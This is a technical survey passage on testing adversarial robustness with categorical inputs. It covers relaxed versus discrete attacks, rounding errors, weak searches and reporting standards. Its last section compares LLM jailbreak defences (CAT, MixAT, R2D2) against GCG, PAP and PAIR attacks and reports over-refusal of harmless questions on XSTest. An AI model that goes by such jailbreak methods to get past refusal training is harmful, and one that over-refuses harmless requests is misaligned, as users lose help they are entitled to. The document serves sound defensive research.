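The second model seems to have lost almost all its vulnerability when tested with the gradient attack it was built against, but under CAA it is hardly better than the original. The third model is a real improvement, but its score of 69.4% also comes from the attack used to build it, so other attacks might lower that score. The search was also short. The undefended models' accuracy on this dataset more than halved when MOEVA ran for 200 generations instead of 50.

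Djilani and colleagues then submitted the records that CAA had produced against one model to the others. This transfer attack needs only one prediction per record, and it sometimes lowered accuracy more than a direct attack. A random forest on the loan data kept 27.5% accuracy when CAA attacked it directly, but only 6.5% on records made to fool VIME. A neural network's gradients can guide an attack when a search on a forest's own scores often has little to guide it. Transfer attacks may therefore also be stronger against the tree models with robust embeddings, which Kireev and colleagues tested with a search on the trees themselves.

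### A minimum test

These results suggest a test that most researchers could run on a defended model:

1. Enumerate every single substitution for every test record, and check the prediction each time. This gives the exact adversarial accuracy at a budget of one. Any attack that leaves a higher accuracy at the same budget has missed something, and probably misses more at larger budgets. Where two substitutions are affordable, as on Splice, enumerate those as well.
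2. For larger budgets, run several attacks of different kinds: at least one that uses gradients, one that only queries the model, and a transfer of successful records from an undefended model. None of them should be merely the attack used in training.
3. Count a record as broken if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack breaks 40% of the records and another 45%, together they may break anything from 45% to 85%, and only a comparison record by record shows which. Carry every success over to the larger budgets too, so that accuracy cannot rise with the budget.
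4. Raise the budget until accuracy clearly falls, and give the searches more steps or draws until the result stops changing. If accuracy stays high even when the attacker may change every mutable feature, either the model hardly uses those features or the attacks do not work. Training a model without the features, as in the fraud example, helps to tell these cases apart.
5. Check every output with code that is independent of the attack. It must be a valid record with unchanged immutable features, and it must still be within the budget after rounding and repairs. Report how many outputs fail this check, because an attack that produces mostly invalid records can make a weak model look robust, as happened on the Lending Club data.

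## Why relaxed and discrete tests disagree, and how to find the cause

A relaxed attack may output fractional values, while a discrete attack always outputs a valid record. The same model can have very different accuracies under the two attacks, and either accuracy can be higher.

Fractional inputs can cause a mismatch in training or in testing. In training, the defender protects the model against the wrong set of inputs, which leaves the model worse than it could be. A mismatch in testing makes the model's score misleading but doesn't change the model. Running different attacks on the same model measures the testing mismatch, and running the same attack on models trained in different ways measures the training mismatch.

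Djilani and colleagues' results for TabPFNv2 on the phishing data allow both comparisons, although their two attacks, a gradient attack and CAA, differ mainly in how they search. When the model was defended with the gradient attack, the gradient test overstated its accuracy under attack by at least 68.8 points. Defending with CAA instead of the gradient attack raised accuracy under CAA by 43.5 points.

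### What a relaxed score can prove

Let $A(x)$ be the discrete attack set, as before, and $R(x)$ the relaxed set. Write $\rho(S)$ for the true accuracy over a set, which is the share of test records whose margin stays positive everywhere in $S(x)$. If $R(x)$ contains $A(x)$, an attacker in $R(x)$ has every option of the real attacker and some more, so

$$\min_{x'\in R(x)} m(x')\ \le\ \min_{x'\in A(x)} m(x')\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \rho(R)\le\rho(A).$$

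An actual attack tries only some of the points. Write $\hat\rho$ for the accuracy it reports. The attack can miss misclassified points but cannot invent them, so

$$\hat\rho(R)\ge\rho(R)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\hat\rho(A)\ge\rho(A).$$

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives a similar inequality for searches over a finite list of text paraphrases.

These inequalities do not determine whether the relaxed score $\hat\rho(R)$ is above or below the accuracy that matters, $\rho(A)$. The difference between them has two parts, neither of which can be negative:

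$$\hat\rho(R)-\rho(A)=\underbrace{\big[\hat\rho(R)-\rho(R)\big]}_{\text{search error}}-\underbrace{\big[\rho(A)-\rho(R)\big]}_{\text{relaxation gap}}.$$

The search error makes the model look more robust than it is, and the relaxation gap makes it look less robust. If both are 10 points, they cancel, and the relaxed score is correct only by coincidence.

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) splits a similar discrepancy into parts, for networks that mix several logic gates at each position during training and keep only the strongest one afterwards. The best relaxed network is at least as good as the best discrete one, and imperfect training can only make the trained relaxed network worse than the best relaxed one. Converting the trained mixture into single gates can improve or worsen performance, just as rounding an attack's output can make the attack stronger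 or weaker.

A relaxed test does give a bound if someone finds the lowest margin over $R(x)$ exactly, or proves a lower limit for it. The theorem in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* about the largest reachable value also needs the true optimum, which gradient steps on a neural network do not guarantee. The other way to get a bound is to round each output and discard any that is invalid or over budget. The relaxed attack then becomes a discrete attack, and its score is an upper limit. Together, the two bounds give

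$$\text{share certified over }R\ \le\ \rho(A)\ \le\ \text{accuracy after rounding and checking}.$$

For example, if interval bounds certify 55% of the records and 72% survive the rounded attack, the true accuracy lies between 55% and 72%. A score of 65% on the fractional outputs would not narrow this range.

All of this assumes both tests use the same model. The paraphrase paper compares an exact search with a linear approximation of the model, so its inequality holds only up to the error of that approximation. Similarly, a relaxed attack on a neural network used in place of a random forest gives no bound for the forest unless someone runs the rounded records through the forest.

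### Two margins that mislead the relaxed attack

Suppose that a fraudster can change only the device type, which has two values. Let $t$ be the share of the mass on the new device, so that the one-hot vector is $(1-t,\ t)$. A real fraudster can choose only $t=0$ or $t=1$. The margins of two transactions might depend on $t$ as follows:

| Share $t$ on the new device | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
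| Dip: $1-6t(1-t)$ | 1 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 1 |
| Hump: $1+2t-4t^2$ | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |

For the dip, the slope at $t=0$ is −6, so PGD moves towards the new device. If it follows the slope of the margin with a step size of 0.05, it goes to 0.30, 0.42 and 0.47 and settles at 0.5, where the model misclassifies the input. The margin is 1 for both real devices, so the relaxed test understates the model's robustness. Adversarial training would adjust the model to correct its score on an input that nobody can submit.

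For the hump, the slope at $t=0$ is +2, so moving a little mass to the new device raises the margin. PGD therefore steps in the opposite direction, to a negative $t$, and the projection returns it to 0. This repeats at every step, so the relaxed test overstates robustness by counting the transaction as safe, although a full switch gives a margin of −1. In adversarial training, this attack would return the unaltered transaction, so the defender would run 20 attack steps and still get ordinary training.

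*TabAttackBench* concentrates on white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, partly because they represent the worst case. But that knowledge doesn't help an attacker who uses it only to follow the gradient. PGD fails on the hump, while a fraudster who knows nothing about the model succeeds by trying the other device.

A random starting point would often solve this problem. The slope leads to the new device from any $t$ above 0.25, so a start drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 works 75% of the time, and five independent starts all fail only 0.1% of the time. *TabAttackBench* treats the random start as one of the features that distinguish PGD from an earlier method. However, Cat-PGD, the attack by Kireev and colleagues, always starts from the original record.

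Now take 1,000 transactions that the model classifies correctly. Let 100 have the dip and 100 the hump, and let the other 800 be safe everywhere:

| Transactions | Number | PGD on fractional inputs | Best relaxed attack | Best real switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | 100 | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Hump | 100 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Others | 800 | fails | fails | fails |
| Accuracy | 1,000 | 90% | 80% | 90% |

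PGD reports the correct accuracy, 90%, but is wrong about 200 transactions. It counts 100 vulnerable transactions (the humps) as robust and 100 robust ones (the dips) as vulnerable, so the errors cancel in the total. With 300 humps and 100 dips, it would still report 90%, but the true accuracy would be 70%. With 100 humps and 300 dips, it would report 70%, but the true accuracy would be 90%.

Comparing the attacks record by record reveals errors that cancel out in the totals. If the relaxed attack fails but a valid record in the relaxed set fools the model, the relaxed search was too weak. If only the relaxed attack succeeds, the model may be vulnerable only to fractional inputs, or the discrete attack may have missed a valid record that fools the model. Trying every permitted substitution shows which is true, if there are few enough to test.

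### Causes and checks

The table lists the common causes of disagreement, roughly in the order of how much computation the checks need.

| Cause | Makes the model look | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ball too small | Usually more robust | Convert the radius into substitutions and count the valid records inside it |
| Invalid points count as successes | Less robust | Check every output with separate code and count the successes again |
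| Unaffordable changes count as successes | Less robust | Recalculate the cost after rounding, and remove values that cost more than the whole budget |
| Rounding undoes the attack | More robust | Count the rounded records that are identical to the original |
| Misleading gradients | More robust | Compare the effect that the gradient predicts for each single substitution with the actual effect |
| Weak search | More robust | Enumerate single substitutions, then add steps, restarts and different attacks |

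#### The wrong set

Orsini and colleagues point out that the smooth balls used in earlier robustness tests do not fit categorical data. These balls can mislead in both directions. With an l2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can move at most 35% of the device's mass to another category. If the margin is $1-2t$, where $t$ is the fraction moved, its lowest value in the ball is 0.29, so even a perfect search finds no attack on the transaction, although actually switching the device gives a margin of −1.

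The same ball produces the opposite error at the dip. At $t=0.35$ the margin is −0.37, so the attack succeeds even though the original is the only valid record in the ball. The inequality $\rho(R)\le\rho(A)$ is guaranteed only when the relaxed set contains the discrete set, and this ball is too small to contain it.

Invalid points can make an attack look far more successful than it is. Silva and colleagues tested a tree-based CatBoost model on 1,000 records with features such as the network protocol. Two attacks that ignore the structure of tabular data, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack, made the model assign every record to the attacker's chosen class. This 100% success rate fell below 1% after an adjustment for distance, because the altered records were neither realistic nor valid. The adjusted rate combines distance and validity, so it does not show how many records broke a rule.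 A count of valid successes within the budget would be easier to interpret.

Discarding invalid outputs carries the opposite risk, as the Lending Club results showed, so the test also needs an attack that follows the rules.

Partial purchases, such as half of a 20-dollar Visa for 10 dollars, need a separate check because the rounded record can be valid but cost more than the budget. Counting either the fractional record or the over-budget rounded record as a success understates the model's robustness.

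#### Rounding

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a bound on the effect of rounding. In that work, the attacker manipulates training data by choosing whole-number weights, and one method first finds fractional weights and then rounds them. Let $F$ be the quantity the attacker wants to keep low, $w$ the fractional solution and $\hat w$ the rounded one. If $\xi$ limits how fast the gradient of $F$ can change, then

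$$F(\hat w)-F(w)\ \le\ \nabla F(w)^{\top}(\hat w-w)+\frac{\xi}{2}\lVert\hat w-w\rVert_2^2.$$

The dip shows how large this effect can be. If $F$ is the margin as a function of $t$, then $\xi=12$. At $t=0.5$, the gradient is zero and either device is 0.5 away, so the bound is $6\times0.25=1.5$, which is exactly how much the margin rises, from −0.5 to 1. At a distance of 0.02 from a real device, the last term would be only 0.0024. It therefore helps to report how close the attack's outputs are to one-hot vectors, for example by giving the average size of the largest entry.

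The bound compares the rounded solution with the fractional one the attack reached, not with the best valid solution, so an attack can lose nothing in rounding and still miss the most harmful substitution. The logic-gate paper similarly notes that keeping the strongest gates need not give the best discrete network, even if conversion does not change the network's performance.

Rounding can also help the attacker. If a search on the hump stops at $t=0.6$, the margin is still 0.76 and the model classifies the input correctly. Rounding completes the switch and lowers the margin to −1. Accuracy can therefore be lower after rounding than before it.

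If many rounded records equal their originals, a second rounding rule can recover some of the lost attacks. For each feature, this rule selects the largest entry other than the original value. It makes these substitutions one at a time, starting with the feature where the most mass left the original value, and stops at the budget. The prediction is checked after each substitution. This takes at most one extra prediction per substitution and prevents the rounded record from automatically reverting to the original.

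#### The search

For the hump, the gradient at the original record predicts a margin of 3 after the switch, but the actual margin is −1. A defender who has enumerated the single substitutions already knows their actual effects, so comparing them with the predictions takes only one gradient per record. If the gradient often predicts a change in the wrong direction, a good score against PGD is weak evidence of robustness.

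A search that is too weak makes a model look more robust than it is, even when the records are valid and the budget is correct. When Xu and colleagues allowed two substitutions on IPS, 36.3% of the records survived the quick greedy search guided by gradients, but only 18.8% survived on the same model when the search ranked features by loss and tried all combinations.

Single gradient attacks also tend to overestimate robustness on images, so researchers often combine several, according to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The standard combination, AutoAttack, includes attacks with and without access to the model's internals. The paper also mentions LAFEAT, a single method that uses the network's internal features to make stronger attacks, so the number of attacks alone does not show how thorough a test is. For one-hot data,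 combining image attacks would strengthen the search, but it would still cover the wrong set of inputs if all the attacks search the same ball.

#### Reading three scores together

Three accuracies for the same model and budget can narrow down the cause: before rounding, after rounding, and under a separate discrete attack.

| Before rounding | After rounding | Discrete attack | Likely explanation |
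|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The relaxed attack exploits fractional inputs or partial purchases |
| Low | High | Low | Rounding undoes real attacks |
| High | High | Low | The ball is too small, the gradients mislead, or the relaxed search is weak |
| High | Low | Low | The search stops too early, and rounding completes the switch |
| High | High | High | The model is robust, or all the attacks are weak |

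These are only starting points, because several causes can operate at once. In the first row, the discrete attack may also have missed successes, and enumerating single substitutions is the quickest way to check. Changing one part of the test at a time, such as the radius or the rounding rule, then shows how much each part contributes to the disagreement.

### Fair comparisons between defences

A new defence can look much better than an older method because the older method was poorly adapted to categorical data. If the older method trains on a ball that contains no substitutions, or on a box full of impossible records, the comparison mostly measures the effect of that choice. A baseline that does worse under attack than an undefended model is a warning sign.

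This happened in the comparison by Kireev and colleagues between their robust embeddings and stumps trained to resist l1 changes. The l1 method came from work without categorical features. The accuracies under attack were:

| Dataset | Undefended stumps | l1-trained stumps | Robust embeddings | Gain over l1 training | Gain over no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 44.7% | 11.1% | 66.3% | 55.2 points | 21.6 points |
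| BAF | 46.8% | 33.5% | 67.7% | 34.2 points | 20.9 points |
| Credit | 70.9% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 10.1 points | 0.5 points |

On all three datasets, l1 training was worse than no defence. Kireev and colleagues conclude that training based only on l1 distance is not enough for tabular data, but this particular method may simply have failed on these inputs. The gain over undefended stumps is the more reliable figure, and it nearly disappears on Credit.

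The random-forest results include a stronger competitor, a robust-tree method that Chen and colleagues published in 2019. On IEEE-CIS, the forest with robust embeddings scored 33.0 points more under attack than an undefended forest, but only 12.0 points more than Chen's method. On BAF, the leads were 23.0 and 4.5 points. The smaller leads over Chen's method are a better measure of the embeddings' value.

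In Xu and colleagues' text experiments, how well PAdvT compares also depends on the baseline. With the LSTM on IMDB, under the search that tries all combinations, PAdvT has an error 42.4 points lower than training in an l2 ball but 2.6 points higher than ASCC. Poor tuning may explain part of the 42.4-point gap, since the l2-trained model's error on unaltered reviews was more than twice what Dong and colleagues reported for the same type of defence.

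Small leads also call for caution because Xu and colleagues' tables do not always agree. PAdvT's error under PCAA is 33.9% in one table and 35.5% in another, so whether it beats ASCC, at 34.0%, depends on the table.

A fair comparison would give every defence the same network, the same amount of tuning and a relaxed set that contains the real attacks. Researchers should choose each defence's training budget by running a discrete attack on separate validation records, because a radius that suits one relaxed set may be useless for another. To test whether a tighter relaxation helps, they should change only the relaxed set. The comparison between Cat-PGD and the 2022 method also changed the prices.

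### What to report

Carlini and colleagues published a widely used checklist for such tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but they warn against following it blindly because its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) illustrates the problem. It answers the checklist point by point and names several useful attacks, including a random search and a transfer attack. But for the item about testing with attacks not used in training, it gives only the uninformative answer that it uses different evaluation criteria.

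For one-hot data, a report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat both the relaxed and the discrete test:

- **Both sets.** List the features the attacker can change, the allowed values and the rules that link features. Then define the relaxed set and say whether it contains every record in the discrete attack set.
- **Both budgets.** Give the training and test budgets in the same unit, either substitutions or cost. PAdvT's training threshold of 0.4, for example, does not translate directly into a number of substitutions.
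- **The rounding rule.** Explain how it handles ties, invalid results and records that exceed the budget, and how many records it draws if it samples.
- **The attacks.** Give the loss, number of steps, starting points and running time, and say which attack the defence used in training. Some attacks look for the smallest successful change instead of obeying a fixed limit. For these, count only the successes within the stated budget.
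- **The accuracies.** Report accuracy on unaltered records, before rounding, after rounding and under the strongest combination of discrete attacks, all on the same test records. Add the number of outputs that failed the validity or cost check.
- **The baselines.** Include an undefended model and one without the attackable features, and describe how each older defence was adapted.

Kireev and colleagues report much of this information for their IEEE-CIS experiment. They name the three attackable features and their prices, define the relaxed set, and use a budget of 10 dollars in both training and testing. For TabNet trained with Cat-PGD, their main results give accuracy on unaltered records and under the graph search, but not under Cat-PGD itself, before or after rounding. Those two figures would show whether the trained model still fails on fractional inputs that no fraudster can submit.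 If it does, some of the 4.1-point loss in clean accuracy from this training may be avoidable.

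## Measured gaps in malware, network, image and language models

Few papers report the same model's performance on both impossible and valid inputs. In those that do, the two results often differ by tens of percentage points.

### An intrusion detector under valid and invalid attacks

Silva and colleagues used their testing tool, AURORA, to attack a CatBoost model that sorts network connections into harmless traffic and three types of intrusion. The model uses two numeric features (the bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (the protocol and the state of the connection). It classified 99.3% of the 1,000 test records correctly. Its training included no defence, so the experiment shows only how the choice of attack affects the measured robustness.

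The unconstrained attacks treated every one-hot column as a number that could take any value. HopSkipJumpAttack entered values of up to 247,739 in the connection-state columns, which may hold only 0 or 1. The constrained versions ran the same search, then rounded whole-number features and kept only the largest entry of each categorical feature. The study also included A2PM, which two of the same researchers had helped to develop for tabular data. In the table, any wrong class counts as a success, and the adjusted rate is AURORA's correction for unrealistic attacks.

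| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Predictions changed | Adjusted rate | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, unconstrained | 31.2% | 68.8% | 0.1% | 147.2 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, unconstrained | 18.8% | 81.8% | 0.12% | 147.2 |
| Boundary Attack, constrained | 90.1% | 9.4% | 10.2% | 2.0 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, constrained | 57.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 4.0 |
| A2PM | 11.3% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 2.05 |

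HopSkipJumpAttack lowered the model's accuracy by 38.5 points more when it could produce invalid records than when it was limited to valid ones. A2PM followed the rules for categorical features and still reduced accuracy to 11.3%, below the model's accuracy under either version of HopSkipJumpAttack. The constrained version therefore missed valid attacks. The model is weaker than even the unconstrained version suggested, although that version counted impossible records as successes.

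The results were similar when the attacks had to make intrusions pass as harmless traffic. The unconstrained versions of Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 100% of the records, while the constrained versions succeeded on 12.2% and 48.3%. A2PM succeeded on 84.5%.

The constrained attacks probably did worse because they apply the rules only after the search ends, when rounding can undo the attack. Their search was also weak. Boundary Attack changed 10.9% of predictions to the harmless class when that was its only target, but changed only 9.4% when any wrong class counted, even though every success at the first task is also a success at the second. ZerothOrderOptimization changed no predictions. It estimates gradients from small changes to the input, which rarely change a tree-based model's output.

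### Reducing the weight of invalid records

AURORA reduces the weight of an attack if its records are far from the originals. The distance $D$ combines the scaled numeric change with the number of one-hot columns that changed. The threshold $T$ is twice the number of categorical features plus the medians of the numeric ones, which gives about 4.03 here. With $x=\max(0,\,D-T)$, the success rate is multiplied by

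$$a=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x=0,\\ 1-0.9\,x/T & \text{if } 0<x\le T,\\ \dfrac{T}{20\,(x-T/2)} & \text{if } x>T.\end{cases}$$

For the unconstrained attacks targeting the harmless class, $D=145.6$ and $T=4.02$, so $a$ is about 0.0014 and the success rate falls from 100% to 0.14%.

AURORA adds a penalty of about 0.8 to the distance for each violation of the one-hot rules, but only if the record is already beyond the threshold. Excluding invalid records would be stricter. A record with two protocols differs from the original in one column, so if its numeric features stay the same, its distance is 1 and it counts as a full success, although no such connection can exist.

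The published rates also match a single factor computed from the median distance and applied to the whole attack. If the tool works this way, an attack can keep its full success rate even if 40% of its successes are invalid and far away. If 60% are invalid and far away, the factor removes almost all of the valid 40% too. The adjusted rate of 10.2% for the constrained Boundary Attack must be a mistake, because $a$ never exceeds 1 and the unadjusted rate is 9.4%.

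AURORA then combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most robust. The worst-case score, which uses the most effective attack for each goal, was 13 with A2PM and the constrained attacks but 73 with the unconstrained ones. Silva and colleagues warn that a user who ran only the unconstrained attacks would consider a very weak model robust.

Excluding the invalid records would not have prevented this mistake. The score is 73 rather than 100 mainly because one of its three components, the relative drop in accuracy, is not adjusted for distance and still counts the invalid successes. If all the unconstrained successes were invalid, excluding them would raise the score to 100, which is even further from the correct value.

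Another weakness of AURORA's standard score is that it averages over all attacks, so an attack that never succeeds, such as ZerothOrderOptimization on this model, raises the score.

The study covers one model with two categorical features and sets no fixed budget. A2PM's median distance of 2.05 suggests it typically needed about one substitution and a small numeric change. Trying every protocol and connection state would show exactly how many records' classifications a single substitution can flip.

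### Thermometer encoding

An older defence from image research replaced continuous inputs with discrete ones. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) turned each pixel value into a row of 1s followed by 0s, with more 1s for higher values. With $l$ levels, entry $k$ is 1 if the pixel value exceeds $k/l$, so 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. The aim was to break the nearly linear behaviour that many researchers blamed for adversarial examples.

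The encoding also prevents ordinary gradient attacks, because its output stays constant between levels and then jumps. Buckman and colleagues therefore used their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), in both training and testing. They reported that the defence raised CIFAR10 accuracy under the strongest known attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the defence with a smooth substitute for the encoding:

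$$\hat\tau_k(x)=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big).$$

The network still receives the real encoding when it computes its prediction. Only the gradient calculation uses the substitute. At a pixel value of 0.66, the first six entries of the substitute have a slope of 1 and the other four a slope of 0, so the attack adds up the network's gradients for the six entries that are 1. This gradient is only approximate, but every success is a real image within the limit. (The paper describes the encoding as the substitute rounded down. It should be rounded up, since rounding down turns almost every entry into 0.)

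The results on CIFAR10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, were:

| Model | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding only | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same limit, so the combined defence was weaker than one of its parts.

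In the original tests, adversarial images made for a different model reduced the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full knowledge of the defended model could use the same images, so LS-PGA had missed many of them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the same conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

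Both attacks on the thermometer model searched for images within the same limit, so the 50-point difference comes from how well they searched, not from a wrong attack set. Training on LS-PGA had the same weakness, because the model never learned to withstand the images LS-PGA failed to find. Athalye and colleagues did not retrain the model on their stronger attack, so the experiment does not show whether the encoding could help after better training.

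The attack became many times less effective when the network also received the smooth substitute in the prediction step. A relaxed attack on one-hot data does something similar when it runs the model on fractional records. It could instead run the model on the rounded record and use the gradient there to update the fractional one. The search would then never depend on the model's output for fractional inputs, although the gradient at a valid record can still be misleading. The smooth substitute can't be used for card brands, because it relies on the order of the pixel levels and card brands have no order.

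### Training on unrealistic examples

Unrealistic adversarial examples are often much faster to generate than realistic ones, so it would be useful if training on them were enough to defend against realistic attacks. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this on three tasks. They trained one set of models on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked all the models with realistic examples.

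The text models were versions of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The unrealistic examples contained misspellings, such as "pKorly" for "poorly", and the realistic ones replaced words with similar words. A spelling checker removed 87.4% of the successful misspelled examples but only 7.3% of the realistic ones.

For botnet traffic, the unrealistic examples came from PGD, and none of them satisfied the rules that link the features. All the examples from FENCE, a gradient attack that adjusts related features together, satisfied those rules.

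For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which modifies the program file and runs it in isolation to check that it still works. The unrealistic examples came from PGD and from MoEvA2, a genetic search that changes feature values without producing a working program. The malware detector was a random forest, so PGD attacked a neural network trained on the same data.

| Test data and realistic attack | No defence | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
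|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News, PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

On text, training on misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that realistic training gave against the PWWS attack. The comparison is fair because neither model trained on PWWS. Against TextFooler, which produced the realistic training examples, the share was only 12% to 31%. Training on misspellings for 20 epochs instead of five did not close the gap.

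On botnet traffic, PGD training protected the models as well as FENCE training did and reduced their performance on unaltered traffic less. On malware, PGD training made almost no difference. Training on MoEvA2 examples slightly lowered accuracy under the AIMED attack, to 75.8%, even though all the examples satisfied the known rules relating features. Using four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help either.

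### Why protection transferred in some cases

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the two kinds of examples. Cosine similarity is 1 when both change a record in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. Aggressiveness is how far an example moves from the original record, divided by the distance to the nearest correctly classified record of the class the attacker wants.

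| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 | Partial |
| Botnet | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 | Full |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

They conclude that unrealistic examples help if they go in a similar direction to realistic ones, are similarly aggressive and change the same features. This fits the malware results, but the first two measures do not explain why protection was complete for botnets and only partial for text. The directions were about equally similar in both cases, and aggressiveness was closer for text. On two of the botnet datasets, FENCE was about four times as aggressive as PGD. The measures are also hard to compare between tasks because those for text come from the model's last hidden layer and the others come from the input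 features.

The features that changed may be a better explanation. Both botnet attacks made their largest changes to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a model that learns to rely less on this feature would resist both. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that misspellings cover only part of the space that realistic examples occupy. On positive film reviews, the realistic examples had a spread 72% larger than the misspelled ones. But they measure spread as a sum over all examples, so it would also be larger if the realistic attack had succeeded more often.

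The malware experiment does not isolate the effect of realism, because AIMED's changes were also more than 2,000 times as large as the unrealistic ones on the aggressiveness scale. Raising PGD's distance limit above 0.1 did not produce larger changes. The researchers also used 0.1 for MoEvA2, because it was enough to fool the model. Training with such small changes is an example of the too-small ball in the table of causes. Training on MoEvA2 examples with a much larger limit might have given more protection.

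The perfect botnet scores may not show robustness. The attacks only tried to disguise botnet traffic as normal, so a model that labels everything as botnet traffic would score 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues' results on unaltered traffic can't rule this out, because they report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on where the model draws the line between the classes. On Rbot, the AUC was only 63.5% even without a defence, compared with 50% for guessing.

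Like PGD, FENCE relies on gradients. Simonetto and colleagues found that gradient attacks failed on every botnet record in tests where a genetic search succeeded on many, so a genetic search would be the natural next test here.

The hardening procedures also differed. The botnet models trained on adversarial examples throughout, the text models started after one epoch of ordinary training, and the malware detector was retrained once on a fixed set. Dyrmishi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, no amount of computation will make them useful, though they tested only up to four times the original number of examples.

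### Continuous training for language models

For language models, the categories are tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model complies anyway. An earlier defence, R2D2, trains the model on real token sequences from an attack called GCG. This took more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters, because GCG needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to find one such sequence.

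Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, changed the token embeddings instead. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a small vector to the embedding of every token in a harmful request. Ten gradient steps choose these vectors to make a harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely. Training then minimises

$$-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u),$$

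averaged over the training data. The first term teaches the model to give a refusal $y$, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third preserves ordinary answers $y_u$ to ordinary requests $x_u$. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary requests, because its loss keeps the model close to its original version.

The l2 limit on each token's perturbation was between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length must have a cosine similarity above 0.995 to be within 10% of that length of each other, so another token will rarely fall within the limit. The model therefore trains almost entirely on inputs that no user can type, but the whole training needs 299 times less computation than R2D2.

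Xhonneux and colleagues report that this training made five models much more robust to attacks with real text. *MixAT* (2025) tested CAT against a wider range of attacks and found large gaps. It also introduced MixAT, a method that combines continuous and discrete examples. MixAT first rewords some of the harmful requests and then applies the continuous changes to the embeddings of the reworded text, so the balls are centred on real adversarial examples. A simpler variant, DualAT, alternates between reworded requests and continuous changes to the original ones.

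The table shows attack success rates for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, so lower is better. GCG changes individual tokens, while PAP and PAIR reword the request. The fourth column gives the share of requests for which at least one of the tested attacks succeeds. The last column shows the score on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A low score there means the model refuses too many of them.

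| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT, published model | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| CAT, retrained | 12.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Reworded requests only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 10.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
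| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

CAT protects well against GCG, even though GCG uses real tokens that almost always lie outside the training balls, but it protects much less against rewording. Training only on reworded requests protects better against rewording than against GCG. Either method alone leaves at least two thirds of the requests open to some attack, and combining them reduces this share to 15–22.5%. Adding GCG examples to MixAT lowers it to 7.5% but takes eight times as much computation.

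Part of CAT's effect may come from ordinary refusal training. For the published CAT model, the success rate of direct requests with no attack fell from 85% to 2.5%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same loss on unchanged embeddings, so it cannot show how much the continuous changes to the embeddings contribute.

The test is also small. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 harmful requests, and the rates in *MixAT* are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with a test of the same size. Zero successes on 40 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. MixAT differs from DualAT by three requests and from retrained CAT by 21.

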